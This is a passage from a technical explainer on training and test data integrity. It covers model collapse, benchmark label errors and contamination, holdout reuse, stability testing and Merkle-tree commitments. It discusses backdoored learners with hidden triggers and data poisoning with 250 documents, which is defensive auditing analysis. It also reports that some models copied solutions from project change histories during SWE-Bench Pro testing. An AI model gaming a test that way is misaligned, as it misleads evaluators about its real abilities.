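| All data so far, including the original | 1.55 | 1.63 |

The errors are multiples of the first model's error. The middle row shows that a larger dataset alone doesn't stop the growth. In experiments with small language models, accumulating data kept the loss steady or reduced it, while replacing data increased it. With generated faces, accumulation only slowed the decline, and details such as glasses disappeared.

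#### Does mixing prevent collapse?

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, seem to contradict this. They prove, also for regression, that even 1% of synthetic data can stop larger datasets from improving a model. When data are plentiful, the extra error is approximately

(synthetic fraction)² × mismatch

where the mismatch measures how far the synthetic data's input–output relationship differs from the real one. This is the same η² rule that applies to small amounts of bad data in smooth models. More data at the same proportion doesn't reduce it.

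Much of the disagreement is about whether "collapse" means error that grows without limit, as Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the term, or error that stops falling, as Dohmatob and colleagues use it. With 1% synthetic data and a mismatch of 1, the extra error is 0.0001. In a regression with 100 inputs and a noise variance of 1, ordinary sampling error is about 100/n, so the synthetic data become the larger source of error only beyond about a million records. A developer could therefore ignore them in a small dataset, but they would limit the benefit of paying for ever larger ones.

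The dispute is also about substance. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites work arguing that accumulating data only delays collapse. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) constructs a case in which the first model is very accurate, but the second, trained on the real data plus an equal amount of the first model's output, has a fixed chance of collapsing however much data there is. The example is artificial and has to be designed for each sample size, but it shows that keeping the original data is not guaranteed to prevent collapse in every kind of model.

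A steady supply of new real data gives a stronger result. Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, assume that every round adds fresh real data and that nobody deletes anything. If a model trained on n clean examples has an error of order n^(−p), and a fraction α of each round's new data is real, the error after t rounds is at most of order

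t^(−min(p, α))

apart from a logarithmic factor when p = α. With p = 0.5 and at least half the new data real, halving this bound takes four times as many rounds, which is as good as training on clean data. If only 10% is real, it takes about 1,000 times as many. The model still converges to the truth, but possibly too slowly for anyone to benefit.

The source of synthetic data also matters. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) studies networks of models that learn from one another. A model can train entirely on another's output without collapsing if the other model learns only from stable sources. Collapse spreads from models that have no stable source.

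In the largest experiment here, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) tested a single round of synthetic data by training over 1,000 language models with up to 3 billion parameters. When the training budget was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Rephrased pages alone had no advantage, and synthetic textbooks alone were clearly worse. Rephrasing starts from a real document, so it probably preserves more of the variety of real text than asking a model to write something new. The experiment doesn't show what would happen after repeated rounds.

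None of these methods can correct a fault in the real data. Wang and colleagues prove that if the real data in every round have the same bias, the models converge to the biased distribution.

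## Errors and leaks in test data

Engineers usually discover faulty training data or an outdated model when a test score falls. A fault in the test data changes the score itself, and there is normally no further test to expose it. Test records must therefore be intact and of good quality, and must not have been used to train the model or to choose between models.

### Wrong labels

Suppose each of the hospital's test labels, "sepsis" or "no sepsis", is wrong with probability r, regardless of the patient and of what the model predicts. A model with true accuracy a scores a point when it and the label are both right, and also when both are wrong. Its measured accuracy is

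a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r

When 3% of the test labels are wrong (r = 3%), true accuracies of 95% and 97% are measured as 92.3% and 94.2%, and a perfect model scores 97%. Every difference between two models shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2r, here 0.94, so the models' ranking stays the same as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. At this error rate, chance affects the comparison more than the wrong labels do, because each score has a standard error of about 0.8 points with 1,000 test patients.

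*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) gives a more general formula for tests in which people mark answers as right or wrong. If they accept a share s of the right answers and a share α of the wrong ones, a measured accuracy of m implies a true accuracy of (m − α)/(s − α). With s = 0.97 and α = 0.03, a measured accuracy of 92.3% implies a true accuracy of 95%, but someone has to estimate s and α separately.

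This correction fails if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the labels. Let c be the share of wrongly labelled patients on whom the model agrees with the wrong label. Then

measured accuracy − true accuracy = (2c − 1)r

In the earlier case, someone relabelled the mild sepsis cases (3% of all patients) as "no sepsis" before the engineers split off the test set. One model was trained on those records, and another on correctly labelled records from a different hospital.

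| | Trained on the relabelled records (c = 1) | Trained elsewhere (c = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on correctly labelled patients | None | 1% of all patients |
| True accuracy | 97% | 99% |
| Measured accuracy | 100% | 96% |

The hospital would choose the worse model. Errors shared by the training and test labels can reverse any true lead smaller than 2r, which is 6 points here.

### What audits have found

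In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of labels were wrong across ten widely used test sets of images, text and audio. The rate ranged from 0.15% for handwritten digits to 10.1% for sketches. They flagged examples whose labels conflicted with the predictions of a model that had not trained on them, then asked online workers to judge those examples. For ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the workers confirmed errors in 5.8% of labels, but experts who also checked unflagged images put the rate closer to 20%.

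Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models. But on the mislabelled images alone, the model that ranked first by the original labels came 29th by the corrected ones, and the model that ranked last came first. Some reversal is expected, because a model that matches a wrong label can't also match the right one. But the models also differed in how often they reproduced wrong labels, and the larger ones generally reproduced more of them. Northcutt and colleagues calculate that if mislabelled images had made up 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, the small network ResNet-18 would have been more accurate than the larger ResNet-50.

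Audits of newer benchmarks have found much higher rates. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (Jin and Zhu, 2026) examined BIRD and Spider, which test whether a model can turn a question into a database query. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) records a revision of its research-level mathematics problems. OpenAI audited two sets of programming tasks, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and later in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, describes a check of 15 Arabic test sets.

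| Benchmark | Items covered | Share with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 46% revised, another 28% unresolved |
| FrontierMath | 350 | 42% |
| BIRD Mini-Dev | 498 | 52.8% |
| Spider 2.0-Snow | 121 | 62.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks that a strong model did not solve reliably | 59.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 731 | 27% to 34% |
| Arabic test sets | 69,168 | 5.3% |

These rates aren't comparable, because a "fault" can be anything from a wrong answer to a vague question. The effect on scores is more informative. On the verified version of Humanity's Last Exam, eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or answer had been wrong. About a quarter of the items therefore probably contained errors that affected scores.

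Expert review at the outset doesn't guarantee a low error rate. Epoch AI found errors in about 1 in 20 FrontierMath problems when it reviewed a random sample a second time, but a later audit fixed errors in 42% of problems. Those corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*.

Jin and Zhu corrected a sample of 100 questions from BIRD, a database benchmark, and reran 16 systems on them. One system's score rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to first. The correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.32, whereas the uncorrected sample ranked the systems much as the full benchmark did (0.85). These correlations are rough, with only 16 systems and 100 questions, but independent errors should not reorder systems this much, so some systems had probably picked up the annotators'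 habits more than others.

Test scores can be wrong even when the labels are right, because the grading can be faulty. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that about 30 of the first 100 questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, were invalid as scored, and that 93% of the faults were in the grading. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) found that a widely used scoring program gave a mathematics benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70%. Running the reference answers through the grader would catch such a bug with little effort.

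Errors also spread from one benchmark to another. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some wrong labels to older datasets that later benchmarks copied unchanged. Translation introduces more errors. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2026), reviewers judged only 20% of a sample from a machine-translated Icelandic science test to be free of problems.

Most of these audits save work by concentrating on items where models' answers differ from the labels. The Arabic reviewers, for example, checked only items that at least one strong model had failed. This finds errors that lower models' scores, but misses wrong labels that match every model's answer. These missed errors are the most harmful, and they may leave the corrected scores too high.

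The number of errors an audit finds also depends on the judge. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) describes an audit of 8,552 test pairs, each recording which of two answers people preferred. One AI model confirmed errors in 191 of the 450 flagged pairs, but at least two of three models agreed on only 118, and all three agreed on 38.

### Leaks

A training set is contaminated if it contains test items, their answers, or close equivalents. This usually happens by accident, because benchmarks are on the web and crawlers collect them. The training and test files can both have full integrity, since the fault is the overlap between them. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that contamination acquired in training is a property of the training run, so nobody can rule it out when a benchmark is released. It lists five types of contamination and argues that keeping the test set private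 addresses only one of them.

Developers and outside researchers can look for leaks in several ways:

- Matching text: search the training data for long strings from the test set, such as 13 consecutive words.
- Matching meaning: use a model to find training passages that resemble a test item, then have a person or another model judge whether they pose the same problem.
- Probing the model: give it the start of a test item and see whether it can supply the rest word for word.
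- Comparing orders: check whether the model finds the test items more predictable in their published order than in shuffled orders. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to prefer the published order.

The last two work without access to the training data. But *LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) argues that finding that a model has seen an item doesn't show how much this changed its score.

Text matching misses most paraphrases. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a language model whose developers publish their data. They covered 1% of the pretraining text and all the later training data, and found equivalents of 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competition programming problems, and of every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. No standard filter removed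 more than 6.5% of the matching pairs. Some MBPP exercises are very common tasks, such as flattening a nested list, which makes the figure for that benchmark less alarming. The search also found at least 49.5% of the test set for ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, word for word in the training data, a leak the model's developers have since fixed.

#### How much leaks raise scores

Schaeffer and colleagues pretrained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text plus 0 to 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems. Up to 10 copies had little effect on the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to near their maximum. That many copies made up a large share of the training text, about 2% for the largest model and 20% for the smallest. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains vanished, so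 the models had memorised solutions without learning to solve problems. Training longer on fresh text reduced the gains from the copies.

Singh measured the effect in larger models, with 7 billion and 31 billion parameters. Each of 2,048 programming tasks had four options, and the right one depended on a private fact that couldn't be worked out from the task. Singh fine-tuned two versions of each model on the facts for opposite halves of the tasks, so for every task one version had seen the answer and the other hadn't. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 percentage points from a baseline of about 25%. Rewording the tasks hardly reduced the gain, perhaps because the reworded tasks still depended on the same fact. The gain depends on how strongly the fine-tuning affects the model, so one can't simply subtract it from scores on other benchmarks.

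Leaks can improve scores on items that did not leak. Spiesberger and colleagues fine-tuned models on paraphrases of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, and tested them on the other half. When paraphrases made up 4 in 10,000 training examples, the rate the researchers estimated to occur naturally, scores on the unseen half rose by 10 to 11 points. Related benchmarks mostly showed no such gain. However, the researchers had found no natural equivalents of MuSR puzzles in Olmo's data, so the experiment does not show that leaks have raised published MuSR scores.

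In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of six benchmarks averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks. A model fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples alone averaged 42.5%, and one fine-tuned on 1.2 million averaged 61.2%. The leak therefore raised the average by 10.8 points, more than half of the 18.7 points gained by using eighty times as much clean data.

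#### Benchmarks that OpenAI abandoned

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public software projects. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, partly because of leaks. Its researchers had GPT-5 question three other models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description for some tasks. GPT-5 had access to the answers, so another model checked the strongest cases to see whether GPT-5 had revealed too much.

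That evidence shows exposure, but not an effect on scores. A better sign of an effect is that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly call for, and the model's reasoning included details from the project's release notes. Leaks help a model more when tests are faulty, because a model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions.

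OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for an earlier benchmark, then withdrew the recommendation after estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. A separate audit, described in *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found that 15% to 24% of tasks could not be solved as posed. If so, a model that did not cheat could score at most 76% to 85%, which is about what the best models already scored. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories during the test, which cleaning the training data would not have prevented.

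### Using the same test set repeatedly

Using the same test set to compare many models can also inflate the best score, even if no test data leaks into the training data. Suppose the hospital compares 100 models that are all 90% accurate, using the same 1,000 patients. If their errors are independent, the best score will be about 92.4% on average, just by luck. Similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this inflation.

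*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes. The site let some companies, including Meta, Google and Amazon, test several versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. In a simulation, testing 10 versions raised the best score by about 100 points. A model with a 100-point lead over another would normally win 64% of the votes between them.

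The bias is worse when earlier scores guide later choices. Suppose an engineer submits 1,000 models that predict sepsis by tossing a coin. The luckiest scores about 55% on the 1,000 test patients. But if the engineer reverses the predictions of every model that scored below 50% and then takes a majority vote of all 1,000, the combined model scores about 79%, because each score leaked a little information about the test labels. On new patients, it is still right only half the time.

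#### Why stable answers help

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to prevent this. A holdout is a test set kept apart from training. Their argument has four steps:

1. Make every answer about the holdout differentially private, so that changing one test patient barely changes the probability of any answer.
2. Anything the engineer later works out from those answers is then private to the same degree, including the choice of the next model.
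3. The privacy parameters of successive answers add up, so a limited number of answers reveals a limited amount about any test patient.
4. The final model therefore depends very little on any one test patient, which makes its score on the holdout close to its expected score on new patients.

The same reasoning is used to bound the gap between a learner's training error and its true error, but here it applies to the engineer's whole series of choices. Older definitions of stability are not enough, because a series of stable steps can be unstable as a whole when each step depends on the results of the last.

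Their algorithm, Thresholdout, compares a model's scores on the training set and the holdout. If the scores are close, it returns the training score, so the engineer learns only that the holdout score is similar. If they differ by more than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the holdout score with added noise and deducts one from a budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out. The number of questions it can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided few of them reveal overfitting.

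For 1,000 models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires about 7 million test patients even when B is 1. If the engineer fixed all 1,000 models in advance, about 2,100 patients would be enough. The theorem's constants are probably far from the best possible, but a hospital with 10,000 test patients can't rely on the theorem as it stands. For arbitrary questions, *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) states that the required sample grows roughly with the square root of the number of questions, and that no computationally efficient method can do much better.

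Developers seldom meet the premises either:

| Premise | Common practice |
|---|---|
| The holdout is a random sample from the population of interest | Authors choose benchmark items for difficulty or convenience |
| Engineers have access to it only through the algorithm | Many benchmarks are public, including the answers |
| The algorithm adds noise to its answers | Leaderboards show exact scores |
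| Questions stop when the budget runs out | Developers can test as many versions as they like |

A hospital could meet all four conditions by giving data from a random sample of patients to an outside body that runs the algorithm. It is too late to do this for a public benchmark, because its published answers can't be made secret again.

### When the test set has the same fault

Avoiding leaks and reuse would not expose the relabelled sepsis cases. Even if the hospital used 10,000 sealed test patients only once, the model trained on the relabelled records would score 100%, because the test labels have the same fault. Thresholdout would not help, because it guarantees only that the score is close to the model's accuracy on the source of the test records, and that source is corrupt. Adding test patients would make the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Northcutt and colleagues call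 it a fallacy to assume that test labels are correct because they come from the same distribution as the training labels.

The model and the labels agree on every test patient, so there are no disagreements to review. It is more useful to have doctors re-diagnose a random sample of test patients from the original evidence, without seeing the recorded labels. In a sample of 100, they should find about three errors, and the chance that the sample contains none is about 5%. With 150 patients, that chance falls to 1%.

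A model trained elsewhere makes the search more efficient. The two models in the earlier table disagree on about 400 of the 10,000 patients, and the model trained elsewhere is right about 300 of them. Re-diagnosing 40 of the 400 should favour that model in about 30 cases and the other in about 10, even though its test score is 4 points lower.

Both checks need evidence unaffected by the fault. If the ward never ordered the tests that reveal mild sepsis, or the reviewing doctors overlook the same signs, the second diagnosis will repeat the first. Random checks also tend to miss rare faults. If an attacker changed the label of one patient among 10,000, a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including that patient. Correcting every label will not reveal a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the test records.

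## Whether an auditor can test for stability

Even a correct test score describes only one model. It doesn't show how much that model would have changed if a few training records had been different. For ridge regression, an auditor can calculate this with a formula, but most modern learners have no useful formula. The obvious alternative is to run the learner on many datasets and see how much the results change.

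### The question as a hypothesis test

*Black-box tests for algorithmic stability* (Kim and Barber, 2022) works out how much an auditor can learn about a learning algorithm's stability by running it, without analysing its code. The auditor may run the algorithm as often as they like, on any real or invented datasets.

The mild version of (ε, δ)-stability used here assumes that the n training records and one new patient are all genuine draws from the same source. Let δ* be the true probability that removing one training record changes that patient's prediction by more than ε. The learner is stable if δ* is at most δ. Stricter definitions require stability on every possible training set, which no sample could establish.

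The auditor either certifies the learner as stable or declines to. Two probabilities describe how good the test is:

- The error level α is a limit on the probability of certifying an unstable learner. It has to hold for every learner and every source of data.
- The power is the probability of certifying a learner that really is stable.

An auditor who ignores the learner and certifies 5% of cases at random has an error level of 5% and a power of 5%, so a useful test needs a power far above its error level.

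The power depends on how much data the auditor has. Kim and Barber write κ for the number of available records divided by n, which is roughly how many separate full-size training sets the auditor could put together. (This κ has nothing to do with the bound on input length in ridge regression.)

### The binomial test

The simplest test has four steps:

1. Divide the records into separate training sets of n records each, and keep one new patient for each set.
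2. Train the learner twice on each set, once with all n records and once with n − 1, using the same seed.
3. Count the sets for which the two predictions for the new patient differ by more than ε.
4. Certify the learner if the count is so low that an unstable learner would produce it with a probability of at most α.

With δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, ten comparisons without a large change are not enough to certify a learner as stable. A learner whose true rate of large changes is just over 10% still has a 35% chance of showing none in ten comparisons. It takes 29 comparisons to bring that chance below 5%. With fewer, an auditor who sees no large changes has to decide at random whether to certify, to keep the chance of wrongly certifying at or below 5%.

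This looks wasteful, since the auditor could reuse the records in thousands of different combinations. But Kim and Barber prove that the power of any valid test is at most

α · ((1 − δ*) / (1 − δ))^κ

or 1 if that is smaller. The binomial test reaches this limit when κ is a whole number and either δ* = 0 or κ is fairly small (below 29 in this example). For a hospital that trains on 10,000 records:

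| κ | Records needed | Highest power if δ* = 0 | Highest power if δ* = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 100,000 | 14% | 8.6% |
| 27 | 270,000 | 86% | 22% |

Even if the learner is perfectly stable, the hospital needs 27 independent full-size datasets to have at least an 80% chance of certifying it, or 276 under a stricter standard of δ = 0.01. Developers usually train on most of the data they have, so κ is close to 1. Ismukhamedova and colleagues, for example, trained on 70% of their intensive-care patients, which makes κ about 1.4 and limits the test's power to 5.8%.

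More computing doesn't help the auditor. When κ is 1, two training runs already achieve the highest possible power, and even an infinite series of runs on resampled or simulated data can't exceed it. Inspecting the finished models directly or knowing that they are all linear barely changes this limit, because the auditor still can't see how the learning algorithm turns data into a model.

### A learner with a hidden trigger

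The proof takes a stable learner and constructs an unstable one that the auditor can't tell apart from it. In the hospital, it would go like this:

1. However many datasets the auditor builds, they contain only some of the infinitely many possible haemoglobin values. There is therefore an exact value h that has no chance of appearing in any of them.
2. Define a second learner that copies the first unless h appears among its n training records or in the new patient's results. In that case, removing one record changes the prediction by more than ε.
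3. Define a second source of patients, identical to the first except that slightly more than 1 patient in 95,000 has the value h. A training set of 10,000 then contains h more than 10% of the time, so the second learner is unstable on this source.
4. If the auditor's 10,000 records come from the second source, there is still a chance of about 90% that none of them contains h. The auditor then sees exactly what the first learner would have produced, and reaches the same verdict.
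5. A valid test certifies the second learner at most 5% of the time. It can therefore certify the first at most 5%/0.9 = 5.6% of the time.

The limit grows by a factor of 1/0.9 with each additional 10,000 records because the auditor has another chance to come across h.

The second learner is much like a backdoor, except that its trigger can lie in the training data as well as in the input. Ordinary training can produce something similar without anyone designing it. In the backdoor experiments, gradient descent acquired a new behaviour from 250 documents that an honest sample of web text would not have contained. An auditor who only resampled clean text would have found no sign of it. The likeness isn't exact, because the theorem is about removing one record and the experiments added hundreds.

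### Finite data and limited computing

Step 1 of the proof requires infinitely many possible values. Real data are rounded, and many labels are just yes or no. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend the result to finite data and to auditors with a limited computing budget. Let B be the total number of records the auditor can feed to the learner over all runs, N the number of labelled records available, and U the number of unlabelled ones. Write q for (1 − δ*)/(1 − δ). The power is at most the smallest of three limits:

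| What is scarce | Limit on the power |
|---|---|
| Computing | α · q^(B/n) |
| Labelled records | α · q^(N/n) / (1 − B/number of possible labels) |
| Records with or without labels | About α · q^((N+U)/n) / (1 − B/number of possible inputs) |

The second limit disappears once B is large enough to try every possible label, and the third once B is large enough to try every possible input. The hospital has only two labels, so the second limit disappears at once. But 20 blood measurements with 100 possible values each allow 10⁴⁰ different inputs, so the third limit is practically unchanged unless the hospital also has results from many undiagnosed patients. When a limit disappears, this argument no longer rules out a good test, but one may still not exist.

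For large models, the first limit is the most severe. Its proof uses a learner that misbehaves only for certain random seeds. If those are slightly more than 10% of seeds, an auditor who can train only once has almost a 90% chance of missing the problem. With one full-size run, B = n and the power is at most 5.6%, however much data the auditor has. The auditor can't even compare the models trained with and without a record, since that takes two runs.

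A test with 80% power again needs at least 27 full-size runs. For the 13-billion-parameter model in the pretraining study, that would mean processing about 7 trillion tokens. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers now make design decisions for models too large to train more than once.

### Making assumptions

These limits apply to tests that guard against every conceivable learner, but an auditor may have good reason to believe that a standard regression package doesn't react to one exact haemoglobin value. If the auditor can assume that similar datasets produce similar models, a few comparisons may be quite informative. But the certificate then depends on that assumption, which black-box runs can't confirm. The assumption also rules out hidden triggers, which a security audit should be looking for.

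Kim and Barber suggest that the auditor could also keep the existing records fixed and ask only how one more random record would change the model. This may be easier to test, though they leave the question open.

Luo and Barber suggest studying learners that are only partly black boxes, such as a complex model that turns each record into a few features, followed by a simple regression. If that regression is ridge regression, the earlier formula bounds the influence of each record used to fit it. The formula doesn't cover the data used to train the complex model.

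### Reading the training code

An auditor with access to the code can sometimes prove stability directly. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) describes a way to do this by training with ranges instead of single numbers. Each training step calculates a range for every parameter, wide enough to include the result of replacing any k records with anything. The final ranges contain every model that an attacker with k replacements could have produced, and the auditor can use them to calculate the largest possible change in the loss on a given input.

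This needs only a few passes through training, each taking some multiple of the normal time. But the ranges are wider than necessary, and the excess grows with the number of layers and training steps until the bound is useless. Larger batches and tighter gradient clipping help narrow the ranges. The experiments covered small networks and the final classification layers added to existing models, including language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. As with the partly black-box learner, a proof about the final layer doesn't cover the layers beneath it.

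The bounds were far tighter than those from older theory. One method that needed less computation estimated its bound without proving it, and on a toy dataset its estimates were consistently below the true gap between training and test loss.

On the same data, the input whose loss could change the most was usually far from any real example. Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker treat this as a weakness of uniform stability, because such inputs hardly affect average performance. But uniform stability is useful to an auditor worried about backdoors because it covers these inputs, and an attacker is likely to choose a trigger that ordinary data don't contain.

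### Testing smaller models

If a full-size run is too expensive, the auditor could test small models and extrapolate. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) gives some support for this. It compares language models of several sizes trained on ten different distributions. Changing the data generally had similar effects on models with 57 million and 760 million parameters, though the smaller models used 1/175 as much computing. For models that used 1/370 as much, the agreement was poor on two of the six test sets.

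Such comparisons can depend on training details. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that slightly increasing the learning rate reversed which of two datasets looked better. When the small models were trained with a learning rate at least 30 times lower than usual, their ranking of 23 datasets agreed closely with results from larger, carefully tuned models (a rank correlation above 0.95).

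Training a small model with smaller steps could mislead an auditor who is testing for stability. Smaller steps make a learner less sensitive to individual records, and they made poisoning harder in the earlier fine-tuning experiments. So even if the small model ranks datasets correctly, it may make the real learner look safer than it is.

Both studies also measured the effect of changing whole datasets, a much larger change than adding a few hundred documents. The most effective agent backdoor worked far more often in the largest model than in the smallest, so a small-scale test would have badly underestimated the danger. König and colleagues note more generally that tests on small models alone can't establish whether the results carry over to large ones. Someone has to check at a larger scale, which takes some of the compute that using small models was meant to save.

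The paper also warns against replacing pretraining with fine-tuning to save money. Privacy researchers often do this, but it tends to exaggerate how much a model leaks, because fine-tuning usually repeats the same examples several times while pretraining typically shows each one once. An auditor who fine-tunes a finished model with and without certain records would measure how those records affect fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

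### Building stability in

A developer can avoid the testing problem by changing the learner. Soloff and colleagues present bagging as an answer to the impossibility result because its guarantee doesn't require anyone to examine or test the learner.

Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, extend the idea to other kinds of change. To protect against corrupted values, for example, a developer can add random noise to the data, train a model, repeat this many times and average the predictions. Suppose each of n = 10,000 records is a number between −1 and 1, and s = 10 of them, chosen at random, are corrupted but stay in that range. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the average squared change in a prediction between 0 and 1 is at most

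s · (e^(4s/σ²) − 1) / (4n)

With σ = 6.3, this is about 0.0004, so a typical change is at most 0.02. But noise of that size is six times the largest possible value in the data, and most algorithms would learn little from the noisy data. Barber and Samworth leave open how much such methods reduce performance in general.

Chakraborty, Luo and Barber (2026), in *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation*, study how much accuracy estimators lose when they must be stable, for simpler tasks such as estimating a mean. In some problems, stability hardly reduces the best achievable accuracy up to a sharp threshold, but beyond it no method does better than ignoring the data. The mean of n values between 0 and 1 moves by at most 1/n when one value changes. One way to make it ten times as stable is to average it with a fixed guess of 0.5, giving the mean a weight of 0.1 and the guess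 a weight of 0.9. If the true mean is 0.9, the estimate is then about 0.54.

Chakraborty and colleagues cite a proof that a learner cannot have worst-case stability if it must produce sparse models, which use only a few of the inputs. A hospital that wants a short, readable list of risk factors may therefore have to do without worst-case stability.

### What retraining can still show

Retraining is better at finding instability than at ruling it out. If removing one record and retraining with the same seed reverses a patient's prediction, the auditor has found an influential record. Theorems about the statistical power of stability tests don't make that finding less certain.

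Retraining can also support a limited positive claim about an existing file. Suppose the auditor picks 300 of the hospital's 10,000 records at random, removes each in turn and retrains with the same seed. If one patient's prediction never moves by more than ε, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the records would move it by more than ε if removed individually. This needs no assumptions about the learner, because the auditor samples from a known list and makes no claim about other datasets the hospital might have collected. But the test takes 301 training runs and covers only one patient, and almost 100 records could still have an effect larger than ε.

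If an auditor distrusts one source, retraining the model without that source takes less computation than removing its records one at a time. It also shows the records' combined effect, including effects that single removals would miss. The auditor still has to compare the right predictions, because if the source planted a backdoor, the two models may differ only when the trigger is present.

Retraining with new seeds shows how much of a difference could be due to chance, though it doesn't test stability. This matters when the auditor can't reproduce the original run exactly. Suppose a patient's score varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, and removing a source lowers it by 0.02 on average. The auditor needs about 50 runs with the source and 50 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

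An auditor can rarely certify that an algorithm is stable by retraining it with only a handful of random seeds. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers whether retrained models agree on which of two inputs matters more. The number of models needed grows with (σ/Δ)², where Δ is the average difference in importance and σ is how much that difference varies between seeds. If Δ is a tenth of σ, the proof requires at least 45 models for even modest reliability. The paper describes a test with five models as a quick screen with limited power.

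### Why average-case stability does not exclude poisoning

Even if an auditor could certify average-case stability, that would not rule out an attack. Suppose a file holds 10,000 haemoglobin values with a mean of 13.6, and someone changes one of them to 1,000,000. The mean rises to about 113.6. Removing the false value moves the mean by about 100, while removing any other value moves it by about 0.01. The average change over all 10,000 removals is about 0.02, so the mean looks very stable.

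Chakraborty and colleagues find that the gap between average-case and worst-case stability depends on the problem. For the mean of values within a fixed range, achieving either one reduces accuracy by roughly the same amount. When extreme values are possible, average-case stability is much easier to achieve, so it is also weaker evidence about the worst record. The laboratory's range check of 0 to 25 would narrow the gap, since changing one record could then move the mean of 10,000 records by at most 0.0025.

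No such simple check exists for text. If one document in a million could change a certain answer on its own, a training set of 155 million documents would still contain 155 of them, and an attacker could write more. Poisoned documents also work as a group, so removing any one of them may change nothing. Kim and Barber's version of stability is weaker still because, like hypothesis stability, it averages over honest training sets. A learner could pass their test with δ* = 0 and still acquire a backdoor from 250 documents chosen by an attacker.

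## Evidence that the training data are what the developer says

An auditor who can't establish how a learning algorithm would react to bad records needs to know which records it received. Suppose a hospital buys its sepsis model from a developer who says the training set was 10,000 records from three other hospitals. The claim is true only if the records came from those hospitals, nobody has altered them since, and the developer trained the model on all of them and nothing else. Each kind of evidence supports only part of this claim, and the claim could be true even if many of the diagnoses in the records were wrong.

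### Hash trees

A hash of the whole file shows whether the file has changed, but the auditor needs the whole file to check it. Patient records are confidential, and the text for a language model can fill many terabytes. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, lets the auditor check one record without seeing the others. With eight records, it works like this:

1. The developer hashes each record, which gives eight hashes.
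2. The developer joins neighbouring hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which gives four hashes, then does the same again to get two, and finally one. This last hash is the root.
3. The developer publishes the root. This is the commitment.
4. Later, the auditor asks for record 3. The developer hands it over with three hashes: the one for record 4, the one for records 1 and 2 together, and the one for records 5 to 8 together.
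5. The auditor hashes record 3, combines the result with the three hashes in turn, and compares the outcome with the published root.

If even one character of record 3 has changed, the result won't match. A developer could fake a match only by breaking the hash function. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the check, so checking one record out of 10,000 takes 14 hashes. Checking one of the roughly 155 million documents used to train the 13-billion-parameter model in the pretraining study would take 28 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte of data.

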